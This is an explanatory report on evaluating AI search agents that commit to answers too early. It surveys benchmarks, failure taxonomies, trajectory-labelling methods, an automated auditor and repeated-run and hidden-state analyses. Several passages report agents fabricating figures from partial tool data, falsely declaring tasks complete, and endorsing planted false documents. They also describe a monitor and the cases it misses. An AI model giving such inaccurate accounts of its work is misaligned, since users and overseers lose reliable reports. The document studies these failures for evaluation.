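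JafariRaviz and colleagues compared the models with programs a few lines long. For the curve, the program spread 80% of its queries across the whole range and spent the rest near the best point so far. With 48 queries it averaged 97% of the maximum score, compared with 72% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 33% for Qwen2.5-7B. On the tree, the simple program reached 96% and GPT-5 reached 63%. The gap was smaller on the third task, where the program reached 84% and GPT-5 reached 78%.

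Splitting the 48 queries among four separate runs and keeping the best result raised GPT-5's score on the tree from 63% to 94%. A single run could have made the same queries, so the gain probably came from starting again without seeing the earlier finds. With the same split, GPT-5's score on the third task fell from 78% to 76%.

These models searched many times but in too few places. Their error is closer to what Mehta and Datta call commitment, settling on one path early and following it, than to stopping after one source. A harness that requires at least two queries would not catch this error, because the second query might go to almost the same place as the first.

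### Questions that span several databases

When an answer requires several databases, how an agent fails depends partly on whether it is told which ones to use. *DSABench* (Luo, Wu and Xu, 2026) makes agents find the right databases themselves. It contains 815 requests, 618 of which need several databases, and gives the agent a catalogue of 11 to 166 to choose from. One request is about the vocals on a song that shares its title with a certain film. The agent has to get the title from a film database and then use it to query a music database.

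GPT-5.6 Sol, using a search procedure designed for the task, had the best result, choosing exactly the right databases 60.55% of the time. Models that chose in one step did so 18% to 24% of the time. The scores also fall when an agent adds a database it didn't need, so they don't measure only the failure to include needed sources.

The top ten results from the benchmark's own search tool included an average of 79% of the databases a task needed, but they included all of them for only 57% of tasks. For tasks that needed six or more databases, the results included an average of 61% of them, and all of them for only 4% of tasks. An agent that stopped at those ten results on these larger tasks would usually have most of the evidence but still be unable to answer.

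In one set-up, Claude Opus 5 chose the right databases for about 480 of the 815 tasks. In 282 tasks it also worked out correctly how the databases fitted together, and in 94 it completed the whole task with correct results from every database. It chose the wrong set of databases in about 330 tasks and failed after choosing the right set in about 390. Some requests omitted details that the correct query needed, so the agent wasn't to blame for every failure.

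In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a description of each database, which removed most of the search problem. Each of the 104 questions requires at least two databases. The best agent, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, answered 57% correctly.

In this study, the agents had mostly looked at the data but misjudged it. Ma and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the failed runs, and it attributed 57% of the wrong answers to faulty implementation, 31% to a plan that could not have worked, and 11% to consulting the wrong data. In one case of faulty implementation, a search for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE" and mislabelled patients.

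GPT-5's labels are rough. A human reviewer agreed with them completely in 20 of 30 runs, although a second model also ranked wrong data below the other two causes. The labels had no category for stopping early, so a run in which the agent skipped a necessary check could have been labeled as bad planning.

In one dataset, Ma and colleagues corrupted the identification numbers of government contracts so that records in different databases no longer matched. When a hint mentioned the corruption, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made about 54 tool calls per run and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 49. Without the hint, they made about 39 and 23 respectively, never discovered the problem and gave wrong answers.

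### Incomplete data that looks complete

A tool can also return part of the evidence without any sign that the rest is missing. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four models 30 tasks involving files, databases and a local web server, and deliberately introduced nine kinds of tool fault over 2,100 runs. They designed every task so that the agent could work around the fault. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a revenue table and reported a total of $32,000 "across all rows", when the correct total was $48,750.

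Kaynar and colleagues call an answer fabricated if it asserts a wrong or unsupported value. The term is a little harsh for the revenue example, where the agent added up the rows it had correctly. Partial data produced such answers more often than any other fault:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Reported a failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
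| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| All nine faults | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

The 38.3% probably understates the problem, because in 84 of the 307 runs where the partial-data fault was triggered, it changed nothing, for example when the result had only one row. Even DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated least overall (5.5% of runs), did so in 27.2% of runs with partial data.

Some of these wrong answers could be ordinary mistakes, so Kaynar and colleagues ran a matched test in which the fault affected the same tool call but the content it returned varied. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the call returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal. The 19-point gap between partial data and a refusal is the best estimate of how much fabrication increases when data merely looks complete.

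The agents looked at the evidence but didn't notice that they had seen only part of it. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion. In 91% of the runs with partial or garbled data, the agent repeated the affected call at most once. Repeating the call would not have fixed the data, since both faults persisted, so the agent needed a different way to get the answer. With a truncated database table, for example, it could have had the database compute the total, which returns a single row that the fault couldn't truncate.

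Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor, a stronger model combined with ordinary code. Once an error message appears, the monitor reviews each step and can advise the agent. When the agent submits an answer, the code checks whether its main figures appear in any tool result and recalculates simple totals. The monitor can send the answer back once for revision. Across all faults, the monitor reduced fabricated answers from 17.3% to 10.8% and increased correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%.

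The monitor helped much less with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of 324 such runs the monitor never acted, because no error message appeared. Checking the figures against the data doesn't help much either, because a total calculated from half the rows agrees with the rows the agent received. Bronder's checker worked on an easier problem, because its tables showed which field was blank.

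Telling agents to report missing data and never invent values didn't reduce fabrication when they had only part of the data; the rate went from 38% to 40%. The instruction can only help if the agent notices that data is missing. Written reasoning seems to help agents notice, since the rate rose to 52% when Kaynar and colleagues made the models act without it.

### Web sources that conflict

In web research, sources can also contradict each other. *DRNoise* (2026) tests research agents by adding one plausible document that directly states a wrong answer, while keeping the question, the true records and the search tool the same. The agent has to piece the correct answer together from the records, so the false document offers a shortcut. Agents may find evidence for the correct answer and still stop at the false document. In these cases they have searched but misjudged when the evidence was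 sufficient.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with planted documents that support false conclusions. The experiment tested Gemini Deep Research and two other research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, and measured how often their reports endorsed the false conclusion. The rate depended heavily on how authoritative the source seemed, how it presented the claim and when the agent encountered the document. The document's rank in the search results mattered little. Adding more planted documents after the first also made little difference, so one credible-looking page can be enough to mislead an agent that doesn't cross-check.

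Other models consistently classified the planted documents as misleading when they checked them directly, so the falsehoods were detectable, but the research agents still adopted some of them. Screening before the research and checks afterwards reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. When a report supports a false conclusion, the agent may never have looked for a second source, or it may have found a better source and dismissed it. An evaluator would need the trajectory to tell which.

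## Finding early stopping in recorded runs

A final score can't show whether an agent stopped too early, because models often answer correctly without the evidence they were supposed to collect. Zitnik Lab's *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* gives an example from MediQ, a medical test of information seeking. A model with 30 billion parameters answered roughly 60–70% of the cases correctly from the incomplete information it started with. To learn whether an agent had enough evidence when it answered, an evaluator has to read its trajectories. The work goes in this order:

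1. List every tool call and the source of the information it returned.
2. Count the distinct sources.
3. After each turn, label whether everything read so far settles the question.
4. Mark the turn at which the agent answered and compare it with the label.
5. If the agent failed, find the earliest decision that caused the failure.

A turn is one decision by the model and the result of any tool call it makes. The first four steps don't require the evaluator to know the correct answer, so they also catch agents that stopped early and guessed right.

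### Counting sources instead of calls

Suppose the purchasing manager again asks which of two suppliers, A or B, is cheaper including delivery. The evaluator's log of one run might look like this:

| Turn | What the agent did | Origin of the information | Figures still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queried A's price system for the goods | A | A's delivery charge, both of B's figures |
| 2 | Queried A's price system for delivery | A | Both of B's figures |
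| 3 | Searched the web for A's total price | A, through a comparison site that copies its prices | Both of B's figures |
| 4 | Repeated the query from turn 1 | A | Both of B's figures |
| 5 | Opened A's delivery terms | A | Both of B's figures |
| 6 | Answered "A" | None | Both of B's figures |

Although the agent made five calls, everything it read came from A. The comparison site could only repeat A's own figures, so the agent cross-checked nothing, and it learned nothing about B. An agent that requested both suppliers' totals in a single call would have had all the evidence it needed. If the manager had asked only what A charges for delivery, the query at turn 2 would have been enough.

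The number of calls in a run depends on how the evaluator counts them. In the SearchAuditor study, Liang and colleagues distinguish a tool call, which is one request from the model, from an atomic operation, which is one search query or page address within that request. Kimi-K2.6 packed many queries into each request, averaging 28.1 calls but 79.5 operations per failed run. OpenResearcher, a smaller model specialized for research, averaged 40.4 calls but only 36.8 operations, because some of its requests to open pages contained no address. Counting only calls would make Kimi-K2.6 look less active than OpenResearcher, although it requested about twice as many operations.

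The log should record the page the agent opened and where the information on it originated, because copies of one report count as a single source. If the evaluator can't trace the origin, the safest entry is "unknown".

It also helps to record how each query relates to the one before it. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents SeekBench, a method for evaluating search agents turn by turn that sorts queries into initial queries, refinements, follow-up questions and exact repeats. In the paper's runs, agents that had found poor evidence recovered fastest when they refined the query or asked a follow-up question, while repeating a query helped little. The query at turn 4 in the supplier log is a repeat, so an evaluator could have predicted that it would add nothing.

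Longer runs aren't reliably better. *DEVICESWORLD* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested five agent systems on tasks spread across phones, computers and smart-home devices. Qwen3.7-Plus took the most steps, averaging 33.5 per task, and succeeded on 9.5% of tasks. GPT-5.5 averaged 22.1 steps and succeeded on 12.0%. The gap in success is small, but the system with the most steps did not have the higher success rate.

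Agents can also stop investigating but keep working. In *DOGBENCH*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) audited 1,267 attempts by agents to update software documentation. In 33.1% of the attempts, the agent missed decisive evidence and filled the gap with a plausible assumption. In 30.1%, it found one reasonable page to edit and didn't check for others that the same change affected. Some attempts had both problems. Liu and colleagues found no clear relationship between the cause of a failure and the length of the run in turns or tokens. An agent that stops investigating after two files may still spend a long time drafting and revising.

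In the failed searches that Liang and colleagues collected, the agents made an average of 16.7 more tool calls after the decision that caused the failure. Those later calls made up 45.4% of all the calls in the collection, and none of them kept the run from failing.

### Labelling the evidence after each turn

When a task depends on only a few known facts, the evaluator can apply the try-every-value test after each turn. In the supplier log, B's total could still be above or below A's after every turn, including the last, so the evidence is never sufficient. Questions about the open web can rarely be tested this way, so evaluators need a rougher scale for them.

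SeekBench scores evidence from 0 to 2. A search result gets one point if it is clear, meaning it deals with a single subject and isn't vague, and another if it is sufficient, meaning it seems to contain the answer. Suppose an agent searches for a film's release year and gets pages about two films with the same title. The right year may well be among the results, but the agent can't tell which film is the right one, so the evidence scores 1.

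Shao and colleagues developed their labels with experts, who annotated 190 runs containing more than 1,800 steps. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to label 28,493 runs. To check the model's labels against human ones, they measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. In the first version of the study, from September 2025, kappa was 0.811 between human annotators, and lower between humans and models, at 0.754 for GPT-5, 0.731 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.693 for GPT-4.1.

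If two annotators would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.811 means they agree on about 91% of labels, and 0.731 means about 87%. That is good enough for comparing averages across thousands of runs, but less reliable for judging one run, where a single wrong label can decide whether the agent appears to have stopped early.

The model annotator's instructions also create a problem for comparison tasks. The annotator judges whether a result answers the search query that produced it, without seeing the user's original question. At turn 2 in the supplier log, the agent searched for A's delivery charge and found it. That result is clear and sufficient for the query, so it would score 2, even though the agent has no information about B. Labeling results this way could miss single-source stopping altogether.

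It could also make the opposite mistake. The agent might search for A's total price and find only the price of the goods, then search again and find only the delivery charge. Both results are partial, so neither scores 2, but the agent can add them to get A's total.

An evaluator can avoid both problems by giving the annotator the full question and everything the agent has read so far, and asking which facts are still missing. The annotator shouldn't see the rest of the run. When Shao and colleagues asked a model to judge the agent's reasoning, they told it to use only the evidence the agent had at the time. The same rule makes sense for judging whether the agent has enough evidence, because a page can look more conclusive once the annotator knows that a later page confirmed it.

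### Comparing the evidence with the moment of the answer

A well-behaved agent answers when its evidence is good and continues searching when it isn't. Shao and colleagues measure departures from this rule with a quantity they call calibration error. For a single run, it is

CE = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *P*(*E* = *k*) × |*P*(answer | *E* = *k*) − *g*(*k*)|.

*E* is the evidence score at a turn, and *k* takes the values 0, 1 and 2. *P*(*E* = *k*) is the share of turns with score *k*, and *P*(answer | *E* = *k*) is the share of those turns at which the agent answers. The ideal rate *g*(*k*) is 1 when *k* is 2 and 0 otherwise. Shao and colleagues average the result over all runs.

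The arithmetic is easiest to follow with turns pooled from several runs. Suppose four runs contain ten turns between them and each run ends with an answer:

| Evidence | Turns | Answers | Share of turns | Answer rate | Ideal rate | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (0) | 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 |
| Partial (1) | 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.2 |
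| Good (2) | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.1 |

The calibration error is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4. This matches the share of turns where the agent chose wrongly, since it answered too early at three of the ten turns and kept searching at one when it should have answered.

The measure is poorly suited to detecting early stopping because it treats a premature answer and an unnecessary search as equally bad, though the first may send an order to the wrong supplier and the second may cost a cent. Averaging over runs adds a further distortion. An agent that answers from poor evidence on its first turn gets an error of 1, while one that searches nine times, finds nothing useful and then answers from poor evidence on the tenth turn gets only 0.1. The second agent tried harder, but its answer is no better supported.

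Shao and colleagues also report two simpler rates. An agent is overconfident in a run if it answers without ever having reached good evidence, and overcautious if it reaches good evidence but never gives an answer. They tested the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the same model with a few worked examples in its prompt, and four search agents that developers had trained with reinforcement learning:

| Agent | Overconfident | Overcautious | Calibration error |
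|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| Base model with examples (few-shot) | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| Agents trained with reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 8.5% | 0.309 |
| Search-R1, one of the trained agents | 22.6% | 18.7% | 0.319 |

The trained agents were overconfident far less often than the base model, but their calibration error was only slightly lower, partly because that measure also counts it as a mistake when an agent has good evidence and doesn't answer. Search-R1 had the lowest rate of overconfident answers, but in almost a fifth of its runs it found good evidence and never answered. At turns where the evidence was good, it answered only 8.5% of the time, and the highest rate among the four trained agents was about a fifth. The overconfident rate is therefore the better measure to check first for early stopping.

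The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered from good evidence, compared with 8.4% when they had no supporting evidence. Some unsupported answers were correct even though Shao and colleagues had removed questions that agents could answer without searching. They also removed ambiguous questions that rewarded guessing, such as "Who developed the CPU?" The search results listed several people and no single developer, but an agent that answered "John von Neumann" got full marks.

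Overconfident answering is a broader category than premature commitment because it also includes runs in which the search tool could not have returned anything better. To separate those runs, an evaluator has to check whether the agent could have reached a source that would settle the question. The percentages are also weak evidence about current agents, because all the agents in the study use a small model that is long outdated.

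The evaluator should mark the turn at which the evidence became sufficient as well as the turn of the answer. In one run, an agent had to name the winner of the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5. It retrieved a passage reporting that the comedian Jack Dee had won, then said it needed to clarify which series the question meant and searched again before eventually giving the right answer. The extra queries were over-search, but an evaluator who only counted calls would have mistaken them for diligence.

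The log should also record how each run ended, because an agent that hits a step limit hasn't decided to stop. In Li and colleagues' tests across devices, 58.3% of failed runs ended when the agent wrongly declared the task complete, and 41.7% ended when it used up its budget. The balance varied a lot between models. GPT-5.5 declared the task complete in 75% of its failed runs, while Qwen3.7-Plus ran out of budget in 61.9%. A false declaration doesn't prove that the agent lacked evidence, since some agents had the right information but saved the result on the wrong device.

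### Locating the decision that caused the failure

The turn at which an agent answers is easy to find, but the agent may have gone wrong much earlier. Liang and colleagues define the critical step as the earliest decision that establishes the cause of the failure. If the agent had made that decision correctly, competent later steps could still have led to the right answer.

Their annotators marked the decision to issue a query if the query itself was a mistake. If the query was reasonable but the agent misread the result, they marked the first decision that relied on the misreading. They marked the final answer only if the mistake first appeared there. Because people can reasonably disagree about which decision to mark, the annotators also marked the shortest stretch of messages that contained every equally defensible choice. These stretches averaged 4.3 messages.

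If the agent's reasoning at turn 3 of the supplier log reads "A looks cheaper, so I'll confirm its total," the critical step is turn 3, where the agent gave up on B, and the answer at turn 6 follows from it. If the reasoning contains no such sign, the critical step is the answer. An evaluator who can't see the reasoning must rely on the tool calls alone, unless the model's hidden states are available. In the runs that Liang and colleagues annotated, the critical step was the final answer in 16.9% of cases and came while the agent was still calling tools in the other 83.1%.

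In one of their cases, Kimi-K2.6 had to find the surname of a person from several clues, including an economics degree, a 2022 article about online abuse and a spouse whose father owned an investment company. One of the first search results, from a crossword-help site, linked some of the clues to a South Sudanese economist. The agent adopted that description in its next decision and began searching for people who fitted it. It never established that the person it found matched the remaining clues, and it gave the wrong name. The run lasted 37 messages, but the agent had narrowed its search by the fifth because of one snippet from an unreliable page.

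Other failures have little to do with stopping early. A different agent had to find the smallest cube number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways. No such number exists, because two positive cubes never add up to another cube. The agent worked out that 1729 is the sum of two cubes in two ways but isn't itself a cube. It then decided the question probably used "cube number" loosely, and answered 1729. Another query would not have helped, because the agent already knew that 1729 didn't meet the stated condition.

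Liang and colleagues assign every failed run to one of six root causes:

| Root cause | What the agent did | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate Mismanagement | Found possible answers but compared, dropped or updated them badly | 338 | 27.2% |
| Search Coverage Gap | Never looked for or opened the decisive evidence | 284 | 22.8% |
| Constraint Neglect | Accepted an answer that broke a stated condition | 238 | 19.1% |
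| Unverified Source Reliance | Relied on a source without checking its reliability or original content | 205 | 16.5% |
| Entity–Relation Misbinding | Attached a fact to the wrong person, date, role or thing | 141 | 11.3% |
| Unsupported Answer | Gave an answer without support, for none of the reasons above | 37 | 3.0% |

Premature stopping has no row because Liang and colleagues treat it as a symptom. The annotators also had to write a repair for each run, and "search for longer" would often be poor advice. An agent that stopped because it trusted a search snippet needs to open the original page, while one that accepted the first candidate matching most of the clues needs to compare it with others.

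Early stops therefore appear in several of the table's categories. Besides Search Coverage Gap and Candidate Mismanagement, they can fall under Unverified Source Reliance when an agent accepts a claim without opening the primary source, which is close to a failure to cross-check. Adding up these categories wouldn't give a rate of early stopping, because each also contains other errors. An evaluator can avoid this problem by keeping one column for the sufficiency of the evidence when the agent answered and another for the root cause.

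Liu and colleagues were more permissive in their audit of documentation agents and allowed several causes per run. This suits failures that reinforce each other, such as when an agent decides too early that a task is narrow and then misses evidence outside that scope. Having several causes per run also makes it harder to decide what to fix first.

### How often the evidence was missing

Only 22.8% of the failures that Liang and colleagues studied happened because the agent never retrieved the evidence it needed. In a quarter of all failures, the exact text of the correct answer appeared in what the agent had retrieved, usually at or before the critical step. These agents had more trouble using what they had retrieved than retrieving enough.

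That share applies to a selected set of runs. Liang and colleagues began with 3,500 runs on difficult search questions and kept 1,243 of the 1,674 that ended in a wrong answer. They dropped failures with no single identifiable cause, flawed questions, and damaged recordings. They also dropped cases in which the search tool returned nothing or the relevant pages were unreachable, which fits the definition of premature commitment used here. Because the collection contains no correct answers, it can't be used to measure how often agents skipped evidence and still answered correctly.

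Search Coverage Gap also made up a larger share of failures among agents that searched less. The median number of tool calls in a failed run ranged from 5 to 75 across agents. Search Coverage Gap accounted for 29–33% of failures among the agents that searched least, compared with 16–19% among those that searched most. Across the eight agents, the correlation between the amount of searching and this share was −0.88, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Among the agents that searched most, Candidate Mismanagement and Constraint Neglect together made up more than half of the failures.

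Liang and colleagues conclude that extra searching moves failures to a later stage instead of removing them. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from eight agents that differ in much more than how often they search. None of the agents ran under two different search budgets, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a developer made the same agent search more. The share of coverage failures can also fall while their number stays the same. For example, 30 coverage failures are 30% of 100 failures but only 17% of 180.

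Evaluators can still use the correlation as a rough guide. If an agent typically makes five calls before it answers, missing evidence is a good first thing to check for. If it makes 75, the evaluator should probably start by checking how it compared the candidates it found.

### Separating agents that never asked from agents that got no answer

When decisive evidence is missing from a trajectory, the agent may never have looked for it, or it may have looked and come away with nothing. Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, separate these cases. An earlier classification of failures in multi-agent systems had a single category for premature termination, and they divide it into three:

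- **Never requested:** the agent didn't approach the source of any fact it was missing.
- **Requested but not obtained:** the agent approached a source of a missing fact but didn't get the fact.
- **Obtained but not delivered:** the agent had every fact it needed but ended the run without attempting the required action.

Hsu and Lu tested these labels on 18 retail customer-service tasks, such as returning an item or changing an order. In one version, the agent had all the tools. In another, a single helper had them. In the hardest version, six helpers had different tools and information, and the agent had to message them to find out who could do what. Four OpenAI models attempted each task three times, for 216 runs per version.

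A program assigned the labels from logged events, with no language model judging the text. It checked, in order, whether the task had failed, whether the agent had attempted an action, whether it had obtained each necessary fact, and whether it had approached the sources of the missing ones. This makes the labels repeatable, but the method relies on a reference solution for each task, so an agent that learned a fact by another route could get the wrong label. Hsu and Lu checked for this in the runs labelled "requested but not obtained". Twelve contained lookups outside the reference solution, but comparing the exact values didn't change any label.

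With six helpers, 118 runs failed, and in 94 of them the agent ended the run without attempting any action. In 12 of those 94 runs, the agent had never requested the missing facts. In 72 it had approached a source without getting what it needed, and in the other 10 it had all the facts but didn't act on them. An evaluator therefore can't infer from the total alone that the agents should have asked for more information. When the agents had all the tools themselves, only 36 runs failed, and 10 of those ended without an attempted action.

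Every model contacted at least 62% of the helpers it needed, but the weakest model got only 27% of them to carry out the required step, while the strongest got 75%.

In the supplier task, an agent that answers "A" without ever querying B belongs under "never requested" and has clearly committed too soon. An agent that queries B's price system, receives an error and then answers "A" belongs under "requested but not obtained". It stopped early only if it could still have found B's total elsewhere, such as in a published price list. An agent that reads both totals but ends the run without naming a supplier belongs under "obtained but not delivered". This isn't premature commitment, because the agent had complete evidence.

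The labels record where a run stopped but not why. Language models played the helpers and were instructed never to refer the agent to anyone else, so a fact could be missing because the agent asked a vague question or because a helper gave a bad reply. Hsu and Lu had no independent check on the helpers' replies, so they can't say which was more common. They could rule out the step limit as a cause, because agents had 300 turns and the longest run used 150. The study covered only 18 tasks and used models from a single company, so the proportions may be quite different for other tasks and models.

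### What automated auditors can and can't find

Reading trajectories takes a long time, so Liang and colleagues built SearchAuditor to hand the work to a model. The same model examines a failed run in three separate passes. One pass writes a free-form diagnosis. Another breaks the question into conditions, marks each as supported, violated or unverified, and traces the unsupported ones back to the first decision that mishandled them. The last drafts a minimal plan for answering the question, then reads through the run until the agent departs from that plan. A further call compares the three diagnoses with the messages they cite and chooses a critical step and a root cause. A final call writes a repair, a set of instructions for continuing the run from that step.

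The pass that works backward from conditions is the most useful for finding single-source stopping. In the supplier task, it would list "A's total is lower than B's" as a condition and mark it unverified, because no message contains B's total. A human evaluator can use the same checklist without special software.

With GPT-5.5 as the underlying model, SearchAuditor found the exact critical step in 44.9% of runs and chose a step within the range annotators accepted in 58.7%. It identified the right root cause in 54.8%, but got both the range and the cause right in only 38.1%. When GPT-5.5 was instead given the whole run in a single prompt, it found the exact step in 38.3% of runs. SearchAuditor took about 214 seconds and 276,000 input tokens per run, compared with 39 seconds and 69,000 tokens for the single prompt.

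Every run in this test had failed, and the auditor had that information. The results therefore don't show how often it would wrongly flag a sound run, or whether it would detect an agent that skipped a source and guessed correctly. Auditing an agent in ordinary use would require testing both.

Liang and colleagues also checked whether the diagnoses were useful. They took failed runs on 335 questions about recently published facts, returned each agent to the step that the auditor had identified, added the repair and let the agent continue. They compared this with starting again from scratch and with a general reminder to reconsider the approach:

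| What the agent received | Kimi-K2.6: corrected out of 213 failures | Quest-35B: corrected out of 300 failures |
|---|---|---|
| SearchAuditor's repair | 37 (17.4%) | 31 (10.3%) |
| A fresh attempt with no advice | 20 (9.4%) | 15 (5.0%) |
| A general reminder at the same step | 12 (5.6%) | 14 (4.7%) |
| A repair from the single-prompt auditor | 9 (4.2%) | 11 (3.7%) |

SearchAuditor's repairs corrected about twice as many failures as a fresh attempt, though most failures remained. The comparison with a fresh attempt matters because agents often succeed on a second try by chance. The general reminder appeared at the same step as SearchAuditor's repair and did much worse, so the specific advice mattered more than where the run resumed. GPT-5.5 also wrote the single-prompt repairs, so the benefit didn't come simply from a strong model advising a weaker one.

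Bad advice could leave an agent worse off than no advice. Liang and colleagues suggest that a resumed agent still has its mistaken reasoning in context, while a fresh attempt does not. Counting the questions it had already answered correctly, Kimi-K2.6's accuracy rose from 34.0% to 45.1% with SearchAuditor's repairs and to 40.0% with fresh attempts. Both gains depend on knowing which runs failed, which an evaluator can determine in a test with an answer key but usually can't in real use.

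The labels that define a correct diagnosis are also open to some doubt. Four members of the research team divided the runs among themselves, and only one person labelled each run, so it is impossible to calculate how often two people would have picked the same step. Before the annotators began, another model, Claude Opus 4.6, had read the run and the correct answer and suggested where the error might be. The annotators could reject these suggestions but may still have been influenced by them.

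That makes the 44.9% hard to interpret. If two careful people would agree on the exact step only 70% of the time, an auditor as good as a person would score about 70%, and SearchAuditor would be closer to human performance than if people nearly always agreed. An evaluator who plans to rely on an automated auditor can measure human agreement for their own agent by having two people independently label the same sample of runs. The evaluator can then check whether the auditor disagrees with the two people more often than they disagree with each other.

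## What repeated runs and hidden states can reveal

A single trajectory can show that an agent stopped early once, but not how often it does. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different runs. Suppose an agent gets the supplier question ten times. If it skips B's price in two runs, another attempt will probably include it, but if it skips the price in all ten, more attempts probably won't help.

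Comparing runs is also useful when nobody has an answer key, because runs that give different answers can't all be right. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 HotpotQA questions. For three of the models, accuracy rose from 74–82% to 87–88% when Mehta accepted an answer only if three runs agreed, but this left 38–46% of the questions unanswered. Gemini 3 Pro, the fourth model, gained only about one percentage point. Taking the majority answer of three runs added at most two points for any model.

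### Why agreement isn't proof

If B's old price list ranks above its current one in the search results, all ten runs may open the old list and return the same wrong total. The runs use the same model, question and search tool, so they can repeat the same mistake, as copied websites do.

Mehta's figures show that agents' runs are far from independent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right in 81.5% of single runs. If each run had an independent 81.5% chance of being right, three runs would all be right 54% of the time and all wrong less than 1% of the time. Unanimous answers would then be right about 99% of the time, but they were right only 87.8% of the time.

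*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that high agreement on a wrong answer requires one wrong answer to attract most of the runs. An outdated page that every run opens produces the same wrong answer each time, whereas random slips tend to scatter across different answers.

Repeated runs can also fail in similar ways because the agent misreads the task the same way each time. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had coding agents try to fix 50 software bugs five times each. GPT-5 submitted a repair in every run, and for 19 of the bugs all five repairs failed. Failed repairs for the same bug were far more alike than repairs for different bugs, which Mehta takes as a sign that the agent misread the bug the same way each time. Some of that similarity is unavoidable because repairs for the same bug usually change the same code.

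A model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer without consulting any source. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1, an older model, on graduate-level science questions with four options. When at least 80% of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

It therefore helps to compare the sources the runs read as well as their answers. A simple measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of sources two runs share divided by the number of distinct sources they used between them. Two supplier runs that read only A's page score 1, and their agreement on "A" adds almost no evidence beyond what one run provides.

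Some agents cite different pages each time they run. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. The reports cited a median of 79 web addresses each, but the median similarity between two reports was just over 0.01, which amounts to one or two shared addresses. The reports may still not be independent, because different addresses can carry information from the same original source.

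Comparing the order of tool calls is easier but reveals less. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks. When a model's runs used nearly the same tools in the same order, 90% were correct, compared with 61% when the order varied more. But an agent that skips B in every run would also look consistent.

Asking one unfinished run for its answer several times cannot replace separate runs. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tried this on 1,500 attempts at mathematics problems. When three checks in a row first gave the same unhedged answer, that answer was right in only about half of cases. When the same attempts were allowed to finish, their final answers were right 90.7% of the time.

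### Measuring whether the runs have settled

Mehta and Datta examined the model's hidden states for signs that an agent's runs had settled into similar behaviour before they finished. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer of a language model produces for each token. It encodes information from the text so far and helps determine what the model writes next. In Llama-3.1-70B, the main model in the study, each hidden state has 8,192 numbers.

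To compare two hidden states *u* and *v*, Mehta and Datta used cosine similarity:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|).

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies the lists' lengths as vectors. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

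Mehta and Datta took the hidden state at the last token of a given step in each run and averaged the cosine over every pair of runs:

Sim = [2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] × Σ<sub>pairs</sub> cos(*h<sub>i</sub>*, *h<sub>j</sub>*).

Here *n* is the number of runs and *h<sub>i</sub>* is the hidden state from run *i*. Ten runs give 45 pairs. Mehta and Datta intend this average to measure what they call "representational commitment". A high value means that the runs reached similar hidden states, which could happen because the model settled on one approach or because every run read the same pages.

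The agent could search, retrieve a document or finish, within a limit of 25 steps. It attempted 100 HotpotQA questions ten times each, which gave 988 usable runs. Half the questions were labelled easy and asked for a yes-or-no comparison, while the other half were labelled hard and required the agent to connect facts from several documents.

Mehta and Datta's main measure of steady behaviour was the coefficient of variation of run length, which is the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by the mean. A pair of runs with 12 and 13 steps has a low coefficient, while a pair with 5 and 25 has a high one. The measure is crude for our purposes because, like a count of tool calls, it ignores which sources a run used.

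### What the hidden states predicted

Questions with more similar hidden states at step 4 had steadier run lengths. The correlation was *r* = −0.35 at a middle layer of the network, which accounts for about 12% of the variation. Mehta and Datta found this by testing 55 combinations of step and layer, and it remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The pattern also appeared in two other models on the same questions, with correlations of −0.65 for Qwen-2.5-72B and −0.36 for Phi-3-Medium. On StrategyQA, a different set of yes-or-no questions, Llama's correlation reached −0.83 at step 3. The best step and layer varied, so anyone using the measure would have to find them again for each agent.

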